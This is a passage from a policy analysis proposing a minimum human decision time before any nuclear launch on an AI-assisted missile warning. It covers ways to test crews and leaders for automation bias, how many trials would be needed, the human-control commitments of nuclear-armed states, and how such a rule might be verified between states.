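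Real emergencies also take longer than drills. The six members of an expert panel estimated that a fire response that took 24 minutes in a drill would take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. The panel recommended allowing at least twice the drill time. The guidance does not make this factor of two a general requirement, and the factor reflects judgements about locked doors, smoke and faulty radios. If a similar factor applied to nuclear warning, a state could rely on the 18 minutes in the worked example only if people could finish checking, briefing and deliberating within nine minutes in a drill.

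Automated driving has a much shorter standard. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in a lane without the driver's input. According to the United Nations, the original rule has been in force since January 2021. When the system signals the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. It must intensify the signal within four seconds. If the car or its software has a severe failure, the system can begin stopping the car immediately.

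The car must wait at least ten seconds before acting without the driver, who can take over at once. That is only enough time for someone to look up, take the wheel and understand the road ahead, whereas a leader has to decide whether the warning is true, usually with evidence that other people must fetch. The driving rule is useful for its default, which is that the car stops if the driver does nothing. Under a minimum interval for nuclear decisions, unfinished checks should likewise mean no launch.

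The closest proposal in military policy appears in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the group, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. Commanders could waive the delay, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets or shells.

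Viteznik derives the number partly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, and the benefit of more time levels off after about seven. Her upper limit comes from research in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder for soldiers to identify targets. That research concerns outdated data rather than time to think, so it only weakly supports keeping the delay short.

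Viteznik's main example also suggests that five seconds may be too little. She writes that the Patriot operator who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If so, the crew made the mistake despite having far more than five seconds. Viteznik acknowledges that the case does not prove a five-second minimum would have prevented the shootdown. That minimum would give an operator time to read a recommendation, but not to get independent evidence about it.

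| | Minimum time | What the time is for | What happens if people need longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor standard, 1994 | 7 to 26 minutes for a single manipulation | Diagnosing an accident and responding | Engineers automate the action or change the design |
| Automated lane keeping | 10 seconds | Taking over the driving | The car stops |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 5 seconds | Reviewing a recommendation to use lethal force | An operator can take longer, but the proposal does not require it |
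| Nuclear floor in the worked example | 17.0 or 23.4 minutes | Checking a warning, briefing and deliberating | No launch on that warning |

### A ritual wait or a target

A minimum can become a target. Korean safety analyses commonly assumed that operators would start to act 30 minutes after a reactor accident began. Lee and colleagues, who worked for a Korean power engineering company, used the reactor standard to argue that this was too cautious. They proposed using the standard's 7, 14 and 26 minutes instead, because assuming an earlier response makes the calculated consequences less severe.

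They had a reasonable case, since the standard drew on measured performance, and they wanted further verification before applying it to operating plants. But the episode shows how engineers can use a minimum to justify cutting a longer allowance. Lee and colleagues also found that different plants put the same kind of pipe break in different frequency categories, which would change the minimum from 14 minutes to 7. A military under pressure to respond faster could use a nuclear minimum to cut decision time in similar ways, by classifying more warnings as routine or by treating 12 minutes as the time people should take.

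As a safeguard, a state could decide in advance how to use any time that technology saves. If better software cut two minutes from detection in the worked example, the time available would rise from 18 minutes to 20. The state could add those two minutes to the floor, so that the military could not use them to launch sooner. It could also require anyone proposing a shorter floor to show that people had become more reliable at checking warnings, not just faster.

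People might instead sit through the wait without questioning anything. The reported 20-second reviews of targets in Gaza suggest that this can happen when superiors reward speed. Even a passive wait has some value if new evidence arrives during it, as it probably would have for the Patriot crew. The minimum wait for a nuclear decision should therefore last at least until an independent sensor has had time to report. For a missile with a 30-minute flight time, that means waiting until minute 10 to 15 on Blair's schedule.

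To make better use of the minimum interval, a state could assign one adviser to argue that the warning is false and require the leader to hear that argument before giving an order. The adviser would need to see the raw sensor data as well as the AI's assessment.

A visible countdown could also make people feel they should launch when it ends. In the worked example, a 12-minute floor that starts at the call ends at minute 19, six minutes before the last useful order. Advisers might treat those six minutes as the time to act, even if nobody had yet explained the alarm. The procedure could counter this by making "do not launch" the default when the countdown ends, so that a leader who said nothing would not have to defend waiting.

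## How the interval could be tested

The 12-minute floor in the worked example rests on the assumption that false alarms take four minutes to clear on average. A state could measure this time instead by giving warning crews true and false alarms and timing their responses. It could also test whether AI leaves people more or less time to judge a warning.

No government is known to run such tests. In February 2025 about 30 people from government, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command. They knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to expand the use of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They also noted that nobody had compared AI with other ways of giving leaders more time. A classified process might exist, but the participants who worked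 in the executive branch or for Congress had not heard of one.

### What to measure

Hayes thinks STRATCOM's ten secret performance measures also cover how much time is left before impact once a warning has gone out, and how quickly users learn that the system has reclassified a missile. Both measure how well messages are delivered, but a crew could receive every message promptly and still not know whether to believe it.

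Testing the human part of the job would need at least four more measures:

- the time from the alert to the first independent evidence
- the share of false warnings that people reject before the interval ends
- the share of true warnings that they accept before it ends
- how often officials who accept the AI's view can say why

A test should time independent evidence until it reaches the person who has to judge the warning, rather than until a sensor records it. A second run of the same model would not count as independent evidence.

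Testers need to measure both the share of true warnings that crews accept and the share of false warnings that they reject, because a crew that rejected every warning would have a perfect score on the false ones. Accepting a warning here means judging that the attack is real, not deciding to launch. Testers should also count warnings that crews neither accept nor reject in time, and keep them separate from rejections. Under a minimum decision time, neither an unresolved warning nor a rejected one leads to a launch, but a crew that has wrongly rejected a true warning may stop looking for evidence.

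To find out why officials accepted the AI's assessment, an interviewer could question them straight after the exercise, before they learn the right answer. The interviewer would ask what else supported the assessment and what would have changed their minds. An official who can only repeat the AI's "99%" has failed, even if the warning was true. People can invent good reasons afterwards, so the interviewer should compare the officials' answers with a log of what they looked at and whom they called.

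### Replaying recorded alarms

The cheapest and safest test is to feed recorded sensor data into a copy of the warning system that is not connected to the nuclear forces. Software alone could work through thousands of recordings overnight. Crews would take much longer, and testers would time them from the first alert to their verdict.

The recordings should cover each job the AI does. Agahi describes software that would filter out false tracks, compare infrared signatures with those of known missiles and spot faulty sensors. Testers could try the filter with glare that resembles a missile, the signature comparison with a missile that is missing from the library, and the fault detection with a healthy sensor that behaves oddly during a real launch. An average score across these cases could hide a serious weakness. Participants at a 2026 roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good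 at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

A replay also has to reproduce the fault in the right place. The faulty chip of June 1980 corrupted messages after they had left the sensors, so replaying only the sensor data would not reproduce the error. The replay also has to include realistic delays. If a crew telephones a radar site and a tester answers at once, checking will seem faster in the test than it really is.

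Testers could borrow definitions of failure from STRATCOM's instruction, though STRATCOM wrote them for regional warning. A "false report" describes an event that did not happen or did not meet the reporting criteria. A "mission failure" is a real missile event that met the criteria but was not reported by the operator. The instruction also covers reporting one missile under two track numbers, which could make a single launch look like two. To test a minimum interval, testers would also count as a failure any case in which the crew had not finished checking when the interval ended.

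Raw recordings show what the satellites can and cannot detect, so a government would almost certainly keep them secret. Outsiders could not then tell whether a crew with a perfect score had faced hard alarms or easy ones. The AI's developers should not see the recordings either, because a model trained on them might recognise them. Officers might recognise the famous ones, so testers would have to disguise those.

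### Running the AI in the background

Next, the AI could receive live data while its output went into a sealed log that nobody on duty could read. Testers would later compare the log with the officers' reports and with what had happened. A background trial has clear evaluation criteria, time for human review and the ability to isolate a failed system, all of which Lin lists among the marks of a lower-risk use of AI.

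The main measurement is the time between the AI's assessment and the officers' first report, which is the most time the AI could have saved at that step. The trial cannot measure how long people would take to check the AI's output, since nobody sees it. A failure would be a confirmed launch that the AI missed or an alert when there was no launch.

Real launches are common. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which operates the warning satellites. At that rate the AI would see 300 launches in 15 to 50 shifts. Most of them would presumably be shorter-range missiles, some fired in the same salvo, so a good record would be weaker evidence of how the AI would perform in an attack on North America than the number of launches suggests.

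The log has to stay sealed even during a frightening alert. If an officer looks at it, the AI has informed a decision and the trial is over for that event. The log would also stay secret afterwards, because it would show which launches the sensors had missed. A government might publish only the average time saved, and outsiders could not judge from that how the AI performed on the difficult cases.

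### Exercises without notice

Unannounced exercises give a better idea of how officers perform at the end of a dull night shift, because officers who know when a drill starts will be alert and expecting trouble. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* similarly recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

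Someone could mistake the exercise for an attack, as happened with the Soviet radar demonstration of 1978 and the American training data of 1979. STRATCOM's voice report format guards against this by having the speaker begin with "exercise, exercise, exercise" when required, but a crew that hears those words knows that no missiles are coming.

Testers should accept the loss of realism that comes from telling the crew it is an exercise, but they could withhold whether the simulated warning is supposed to be true. The crew would work in a separate command post with no link to the nuclear forces, while another crew watched for real attacks. A controller could stop the exercise at any moment.

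Testers would record when someone first asked for evidence from outside the AI, when that evidence arrived, and when the crew accepted or rejected the warning. A crew would fail if it accepted a false warning or rejected a true one. It would also fail if it reached the right answer without doing the required checks, because a crew that accepts a true warning unchecked would probably accept a false one too.

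The most informative cases are those where the AI is confident and wrong, but they may be rare. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, 300 exercises would include only about three errors. Testers could plant more, but a crew that saw the AI fail every third time would soon stop trusting it, and the test would no longer measure automation bias. It might be better to let each crew work with accurate output for weeks before planting a single error, although each trial would then take up weeks of a crew's time. Simulated attacks raise a similar problem, since crews that face one in every second exercise will come to expect them.

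A full account of the failures would show an adversary which false signals work. The government could still publish the number of exercises and the times without the scenarios.

### Exercises with senior officials

The exercises with crews cannot show whether a president would get the minimum interval or use it. Testing that would require the president, likely successors and senior advisers to take part. Testers would time how long it took to reach the president, finish the briefing, hear the first question about whether the warning was true, and get a decision. Some exercises should begin with an important adviser out of reach, because Blair reports that officials sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time.

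A test would fail if the president ordered a launch on the warning before the checks were complete, or if the call came too late to leave the full interval. Declining to launch on a true warning would not be a failure, because a president is always free to wait. Testers should ask instead whether the president understood the evidence and knew which checks remained.

The president's choice would be among the most closely guarded results. An adversary would like to know whether a president had hesitated or chosen to launch within a minute, and a president who feared a leak might decide based on how the choice would look. Observers could seal the decision and report only the times. Even the times might be too sensitive to publish, since they would show how long it takes to reach the president.

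Former cabinet members could stand in for the president in extra exercises. These exercises would provide more data, but not about the person who would actually decide.

### Comparing results with and without AI

In a fair comparison, researchers would randomly assign each crew to judge an alarm with or without the AI, then switch the crew to the other condition for the next alarm. Both groups would have the same sensors and deadline, and no crew would see the same alarm twice.

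Where testers stop the clock could decide the result. The table uses invented results for the 30-minute flight in the worked example.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leader hears of the warning | Minute 7 | Minute 5 |
| People finish checking it | Minute 17 | Minute 19 |
| Last useful order | Minute 25 | Minute 25 |
| Decision time | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time left after checking | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |

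In this example, AI gives the leader two more minutes of decision time, but people need four more minutes to check the warning, so the leader has two fewer minutes to deliberate. The AI would still pass a test that timed only the call to the leader.

The comparison should also include a group that gets some other improvement instead of AI. The 2025 workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine, reorganisation and simpler technology before adopting AI. For example, a quicker way to connect the president and advisers on a call might save more time than a faster classifier.

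### How many trials it would take

Twenty exercises without a mistake sound reassuring, but they are compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

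The approximation works well once there are a few dozen trials. The last column below assumes four exercises a year, which would be a lot for a president.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time needed at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 5% | 15 years |
| 300 | 1% | 75 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 years |

A president who passed all 16 exercises in a four-year term would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 17%. The count would start over with the next president. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1% from 300 to about 470.

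Testers could use the same arithmetic to set the floor without assuming that clearing times follow an exponential pattern. If they timed how long crews took to clear 59 independent false alarms, they could be 95% confident that the longest time would be enough to clear at least 95% of such alarms. Covering at least 99% with the same confidence would require 299 alarms. Crews could manage either number, but the test alarms would have to resemble those they would face in service.

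Repeated trials with the same people provide less information than the same number of independent trials. If 30 crews each judge ten alarms, and half of the variation in results comes from differences between crews, the 300 trials contain about as much information as 55 independent ones. A perfect record would then rule out only failure rates above about 5%. Replaying one alarm 300 times would provide even less information.

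The background trial has the same problem with false alarms. The sensor in the earlier example raised a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. To show that an AI was at least that good, testers would have to run it for 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch. If the limit were one in a million per alarm, demonstrating it directly would take about three million trials without a failure. Engineers would instead have to calculate the probability from the failure rates of separate parts. Like Marsh's reassuring estimate, the result would depend on whether the parts fail independently.

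A state could learn fairly quickly whether AI shortens the typical human interval, long before it knew how often people would fail to catch a rare error. If the difference between paired results has a standard deviation of three minutes, about 20 pairs would usually be enough to detect a two-minute change in the average.

### Who would run the tests

The risk-assessment memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a common framework for testing nuclear uses of AI. STRATCOM, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the agency that maintains nuclear warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write it, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. They would test how often a model makes things up, how people behave when they work with it, and how both hold up against simulated attacks on the software. They would not measure decision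 time, though testers could easily do so by timing the trials with operators.

STRATCOM knows the warning system best, but it would be evaluating its own work. A fail-safe review, in which a state examines its safeguards against mistaken, accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, could bring in outsiders. The committee that conducted the first American review reported in 1992. It heard from experts outside government, had teams challenge its work and took account of dissenting views, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

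In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) credits that review with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. The best-documented result is the coded locks that the navy finished adding to missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. Much less is public about the committee's recommendations for the command system, and most of its findings remain classified.

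Congress ordered a second review in its defence law for 2022. The Biden administration said it would cover nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. The review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. NTI, which had pressed for the review, does not report the findings, so it is unclear whether anyone measured how long people need to question a warning.

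In September 2026, Isabelle Williams called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new review that takes account of AI, in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she warns that these assumptions may no longer hold. That is a good reason to distrust a one-off certificate for software. It is a weaker objection to timing crews, because a test can show that people fail to catch an AI's error even if nobody can explain why the AI made it.

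A state can conduct a fail-safe review without a treaty or foreign inspectors. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's document collection *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that in February 2026, 75 senior figures from around the world urged nuclear-armed states to strengthen their fail-safe measures. Experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan have taken part in workshops on the idea. If states later wanted to compare results, they might start with testing methods. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes these methods as already partly public for commercial AI.

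The first two U.S. fail-safe reviews were more than 30 years apart. Congress could get more frequent results by adding a timing test to an assessment the law already requires. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* chapter, officials must assess the safety, reliability and performance of the nuclear command and control system in every even-numbered year.

### When the software changes

Even a two-year cycle may be too slow for software. A new version of a model can get different cases wrong, so an earlier version's perfect record over 300 trials may be weak evidence of how the new one will perform. If crews completed one trial a day and the developer released an update every three months, the model would change three times before the 300 trials were over.

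An update can cause problems even if it makes the model more accurate. Officers may have learned where the old version was weak, and that knowledge may no longer apply. If the new version is wrong 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 time in 100, they may also check it less. An update to how the model calculates its scores could change what "99%" means without changing anything else on the screen.

Rerunning the recorded alarms is quick, so testers could do it after every update. They could keep some recordings in reserve so that developers cannot tune the model to the test. If the new version changed any verdicts, scores or displays, crews would repeat the exercises that those changes affected. The warning centre could keep using the old version in the meantime. If it had to switch the AI off, it would go back to the minimum decision time that testers had measured without AI.

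The STRATCOM boards that control changes to the warning system could have the power to block an update until it passes testing. The alarm of 6 June 1980, when a software fix did not work immediately, shows why they should use that power.

A test result can also become outdated even if the software hasn't changed. The Federation of American Scientists wants tests for model drift, in which a model's performance declines as the world departs from its training data. A new type of missile or an ageing satellite could cause such drift. The people involved also change as officers move to other posts and new presidents take office.

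The same 2026 report warns that a tool brought in for a harmless task may gradually move to a riskier one, and calls for a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before that happens. For example, analysts might first use a signature-matching program to study foreign test launches the day after they occur, with hours to correct its mistakes. If a warning centre then used the program during live alerts, the program's record on test launches would not show whether an officer could catch its mistakes in three minutes.

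## How the interval could be agreed and checked between states

A state that set its own minimum decision time would be less likely to launch because of a false alarm, even if it kept the rule secret. Announcing the rule might also make a rival feel less pressure to strike first in a crisis, if the rival believed the state's leaders would follow it. At least seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported some form of human control over nuclear weapons, but none of their statements specifies a length of time.

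### What states have promised

Several of these statements were made for review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France as nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects them along with statements from India and Pakistan.

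| Who and when | What they promised or supported | Does it cover the warning as well as the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, through "informing" |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
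| China, November 2025 | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, through "informing" |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters | Possibly, because the wording is broad |
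| Pakistan, undated | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No, though Pakistan also endorsed a 2024 summit text that includes "informing" |

The word "informing" matters most for decision time. A missile warning informs a president's decision, so a promise to keep humans in control of informing that decision arguably covers the officers who check the warning. A promise about the decision alone would allow software to do all the checking.

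The American promise to keep a human in the loop may have become weaker. In 2022 the Biden administration applied it to "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The Trump administration's 2026 report added "in all cases" but dropped the phrase about critical actions. One person somewhere in the process might now be enough to meet the promise, although the change could be careless drafting.

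American law is narrower still. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act sets a policy of protecting "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions. Execution comes after the decision, so an officer who turns a key satisfies this principle no matter how little time the president had to decide.

In December 2024, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. A minimum number of minutes would be less open to this objection, though states would still need to agree on when the interval begins.

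### Why nuclear states did not support the UN resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, proposed by Mexico, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The official text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The preamble expresses concern that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows", but the demands that follow do not mention time.

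No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, which is not legally binding. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina and Burundi had joined those six in voting against it at the earlier committee stage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

Mennesson and Harjani describe the reasons in a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia said it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject, because the nuclear states had not yet discussed it among themselves. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside command systems and thought it overlooked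 differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose.

None of these states objected to giving leaders more time. A minimum decision time could avoid some of their complaints, because it would let a state use AI in early warning as long as people still had the full interval to decide. Each state could also choose its own number, which would help with Pakistan's point about differences.

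The United States may be harder to persuade than its stated reason suggests. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation warned that the broader resolution could lead to "a global governance regime". Britain and France neither opposed that resolution nor abstained.

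Mennesson and Harjani think resolution 80/23 gives states a place to develop norms and confidence-building measures. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, emphasises how rivalry and uneven commitments limit the resolution. The second view fits the record better so far. The resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for its 2026 session, but there is no known follow-up text.

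### The talks of 2026

Russia prefers talks among the nuclear states, and a forum for them already exists. Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers have met informally since 2010 in the P5 process. They met again in New York in October 2026, but by November none of the five governments had described what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

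The presidents of China, Russia and the United States held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but sets out no steps and does not mention AI or decision time.

The next day Scott Bessent, the U.S. treasury secretary, said that Donald Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), relies on Bessent's account alone and quotes no agreed text, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment. If the account is accurate, the agreement covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but still doesn't address how long humans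 have to decide.

Political disputes have ended such talks before. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China and the United States held one arms control meeting in November 2023, after which China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off its talks with Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At Shenzhen, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts to their arsenals. This may be a sign of flexibility, though a single omission is weak evidence.

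Some experts want the new talks to produce something more specific. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, called the Biden–Xi statement an important starting point and hoped Trump and Xi would start turning it into concrete measures. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A minimum decision time would be one such safeguard, but other states would find it very hard to check.

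### What an outsider cannot see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's nuclear weapons. Verifying that those humans take an agreed minimum time to decide would be even harder.

Spy satellites cannot show whether a president questioned advisers for 12 minutes or approved a launch in 12 seconds. A recording of the call would, but it would also reveal the country's secret procedures for deciding whether to launch. It also might not show whether the president had weighed the advisers' answers.

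Software is almost as hard to check. An inspector could take a digital fingerprint of a warning program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with one taken on a later visit. But the inspector would have to trust the computer that produced the fingerprint, and the state could run a different program on another machine. Access to the program itself would help an adversary design signals to fool it, so even a state that was complying with the agreement would have a good reason to refuse inspection.

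Inspectors would also have very little to check. They can count missiles at any time, but a minimum decision time applies only while a warning of attack is active. At other times, they could not distinguish a state that plans to ignore the rule from one that plans to follow it, and the first clear evidence of a violation might be a nuclear launch.

A state would gain less by secretly ignoring its minimum decision time than by secretly keeping more missiles than a treaty allows. It could launch sooner, but it would again risk starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Its rival would be about as safe as before the agreement, as long as the rival had not made its own forces more vulnerable in return. An exchange of promises may therefore need little verification, while a deal that requires both sides to disable missiles would need much more.

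### What can be checked

Other states could still check some of the things that surround a launch decision.

| Measure | What another state can confirm | What stays hidden | How fast the state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | The wording, and any public change to it | Whether leaders would follow it | At once |
| Observed exercise | That crews know the procedure, and how long it took that day | What leaders would do in a real attack | At once |
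| Shared test methods | How the state measures its checking time | The recorded alarms, the software and most results | At the next software update |
| Test calls on a hotline | How long the other side takes to answer | Whether the answer is honest | At once |
| Physical change to missiles | Whether the inspected missiles can launch promptly | What happens after inspectors leave | Hours or days |

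Foreign observers could follow an exercise without seeing the warning displays. They could watch officials receive a simulated alert, start a clock, make the required calls and stop when the interval ended. This would show that the procedure exists and that officials have practised it, but a state could stage a good performance for visitors.

States can also arrange their exercises to keep observers away. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building rules, a state has to invite observers to military exercises with at least 13,000 troops. Russia announced 12,700 for its Zapad exercise in 2017, and Western governments suspected the true number was much higher. An agreement on nuclear exercises would work better if it required a fixed number of observed drills a year, regardless of their size.

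States may find it easier to share test methods than results, since test methods for commercial AI are already partly public. They could agree, for example, on what counts as a cleared alarm and how many alarms a crew must judge, then each run the tests in private. Perry World House expects militaries to adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to remain relevant for years. An agreement on methods is more likely to last that long than one that names a particular model, since a developer could replace the model within months.

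The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. A domestic auditor with a security clearance could see much more than a foreign inspector, but foreign governments would have to decide whether to trust the auditor. Even if they did not, the audits might make it harder for a military to deceive its own leaders.

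Physical changes are the easiest measures to verify. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year until the inspections stopped in 2020. Suppose a state had agreed to disable 400 silo missiles and secretly made 40 of them ready again. If inspectors visited 18 silos at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 40 would be:

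1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 343/383) ≈ 86%

This would probably catch long-term cheating within a year, but not a state that readied its missiles over a few days in a crisis.

A physical delay also has to be long enough to make launching before impact impossible. A shorter delay only reduces the leader's time to decide. In the worked example with a 30-minute flight, adding ten minutes to each launch would cut that time from 18 minutes to 8. The delay would have to exceed 18 minutes to remove the deadline.

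### Precedents that lasted and precedents that did not

The most durable precedents concern events that can be scheduled. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, including the launch and impact areas. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to give these notices. The notices require little effort, and the other side's satellites can confirm each launch. Russia and China signed a similar agreement in 2009.

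Launch notices work only if they reach the people watching the radar, which Norway's notice in 1995 probably did not. They also cannot cover a launch that nobody planned. India and Pakistan have had an agreement since 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. It did not help when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in 2022, because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles.

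A less encouraging precedent is the detargeting pledge of January 1994, in which Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Neither side could check where the other's missiles were aimed. Reversing the pledge would also have delayed a launch very little, since setting the targets is one of several steps that crews complete within two minutes on Blair's schedule. The pledge may have improved relations, but a leader facing a warning could not have relied on it. Nor could a leader rely on an unchecked promise to wait 12 minutes, though it would give the state that kept it some protection against its own false alarms.

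The most relevant precedent is a centre that the United States and Russia agreed to build but never opened. In 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data on missile launches. Over New Year 2000, Russian officers joined Americans at an air base in Colorado to monitor American warning data, in case the date change caused computer faults. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin agreed on a permanent centre in Moscow. The plan stalled over taxes and legal liability, and then relations worsened.

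The temporary centre had a fixed deadline, needed no new building and dealt with a software problem that both countries feared. Sharing warning data for a trial period while one side introduced AI into its warning system would have similar advantages. If Russia's system reported an American launch and the American data showed none, Russian officers would have a reason to look for a fault. They could not rely on that evidence completely, because a country that was attacking could falsify its data.

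### A national rule and a firebreak

The simplest first step is for a state to announce its own rule against launching on a warning before the checks are complete and the minimum time has passed. This announcement requires no partner or inspectors.

The United States could take this step most easily because its submarines could retaliate after an attack, and a president could adopt the rule without Congress. But Chambers and colleagues valued the uncertainty that prompt launch creates for an attacker, and the current administration wants more nuclear options. A president might therefore adopt the rule in private long before announcing it.

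Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, lists reliable information about a missile launch against Russia as one of the conditions under which it could use nuclear weapons. Russia could define "reliable" as requiring certain checks and a minimum time for human decision, without changing the rest of the doctrine. It would probably keep the minimum short, since it has more to lose than the United States if its land-based missiles are destroyed.

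China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If either fired because of a false alarm, it would break that promise by accident, so a minimum decision time would make the promise more credible. This argument may appeal to China, which is building the ability to launch on warning but still presents its forces as purely retaliatory. India would give up almost nothing because missile flights from Pakistan are so short.

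Pakistan has made no such promise and relies on the threat of nuclear first use to deter a large conventional invasion. It would need the rule to apply only to launches based on a missile warning, so that nobody could mistake the rule for a no-first-use pledge.

A state could also build part of the rule into its equipment. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop a system from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, AI that assists early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Kimball would also keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets.

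A gap between two systems is easier to inspect than a program, though an inspector could still miss a second connection. The gap would prevent software from launching a missile by itself, but it would not give anyone more time to decide, because an officer could carry a warning across it and get a launch approved within seconds.

A state could add a timer that blocks any launch order based on a warning until the minimum interval has passed. The timer would need a bypass for retaliation after confirmed nuclear explosions, and someone would have to decide when to use it. The timer could also malfunction and block an order that the president was entitled to give. American commanders would probably oppose it for that reason, because their "always/never" standard requires that nuclear weapons always work when their use is authorized.

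The United States is unlikely to accept a general ban on AI in nuclear operations. Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball). A rule that preserved time for checking would interfere less with what STRATCOM already does.

### Matching statements

Two or more states could next announce similar rules at about the same time. There is a good precedent from 1991, when Mikhail Gorbachev answered George H. W. Bush's cuts in short-range nuclear weapons and bomber readiness with similar measures eight days later. They had no treaty and little verification, but satellites could partly confirm the steps they took.

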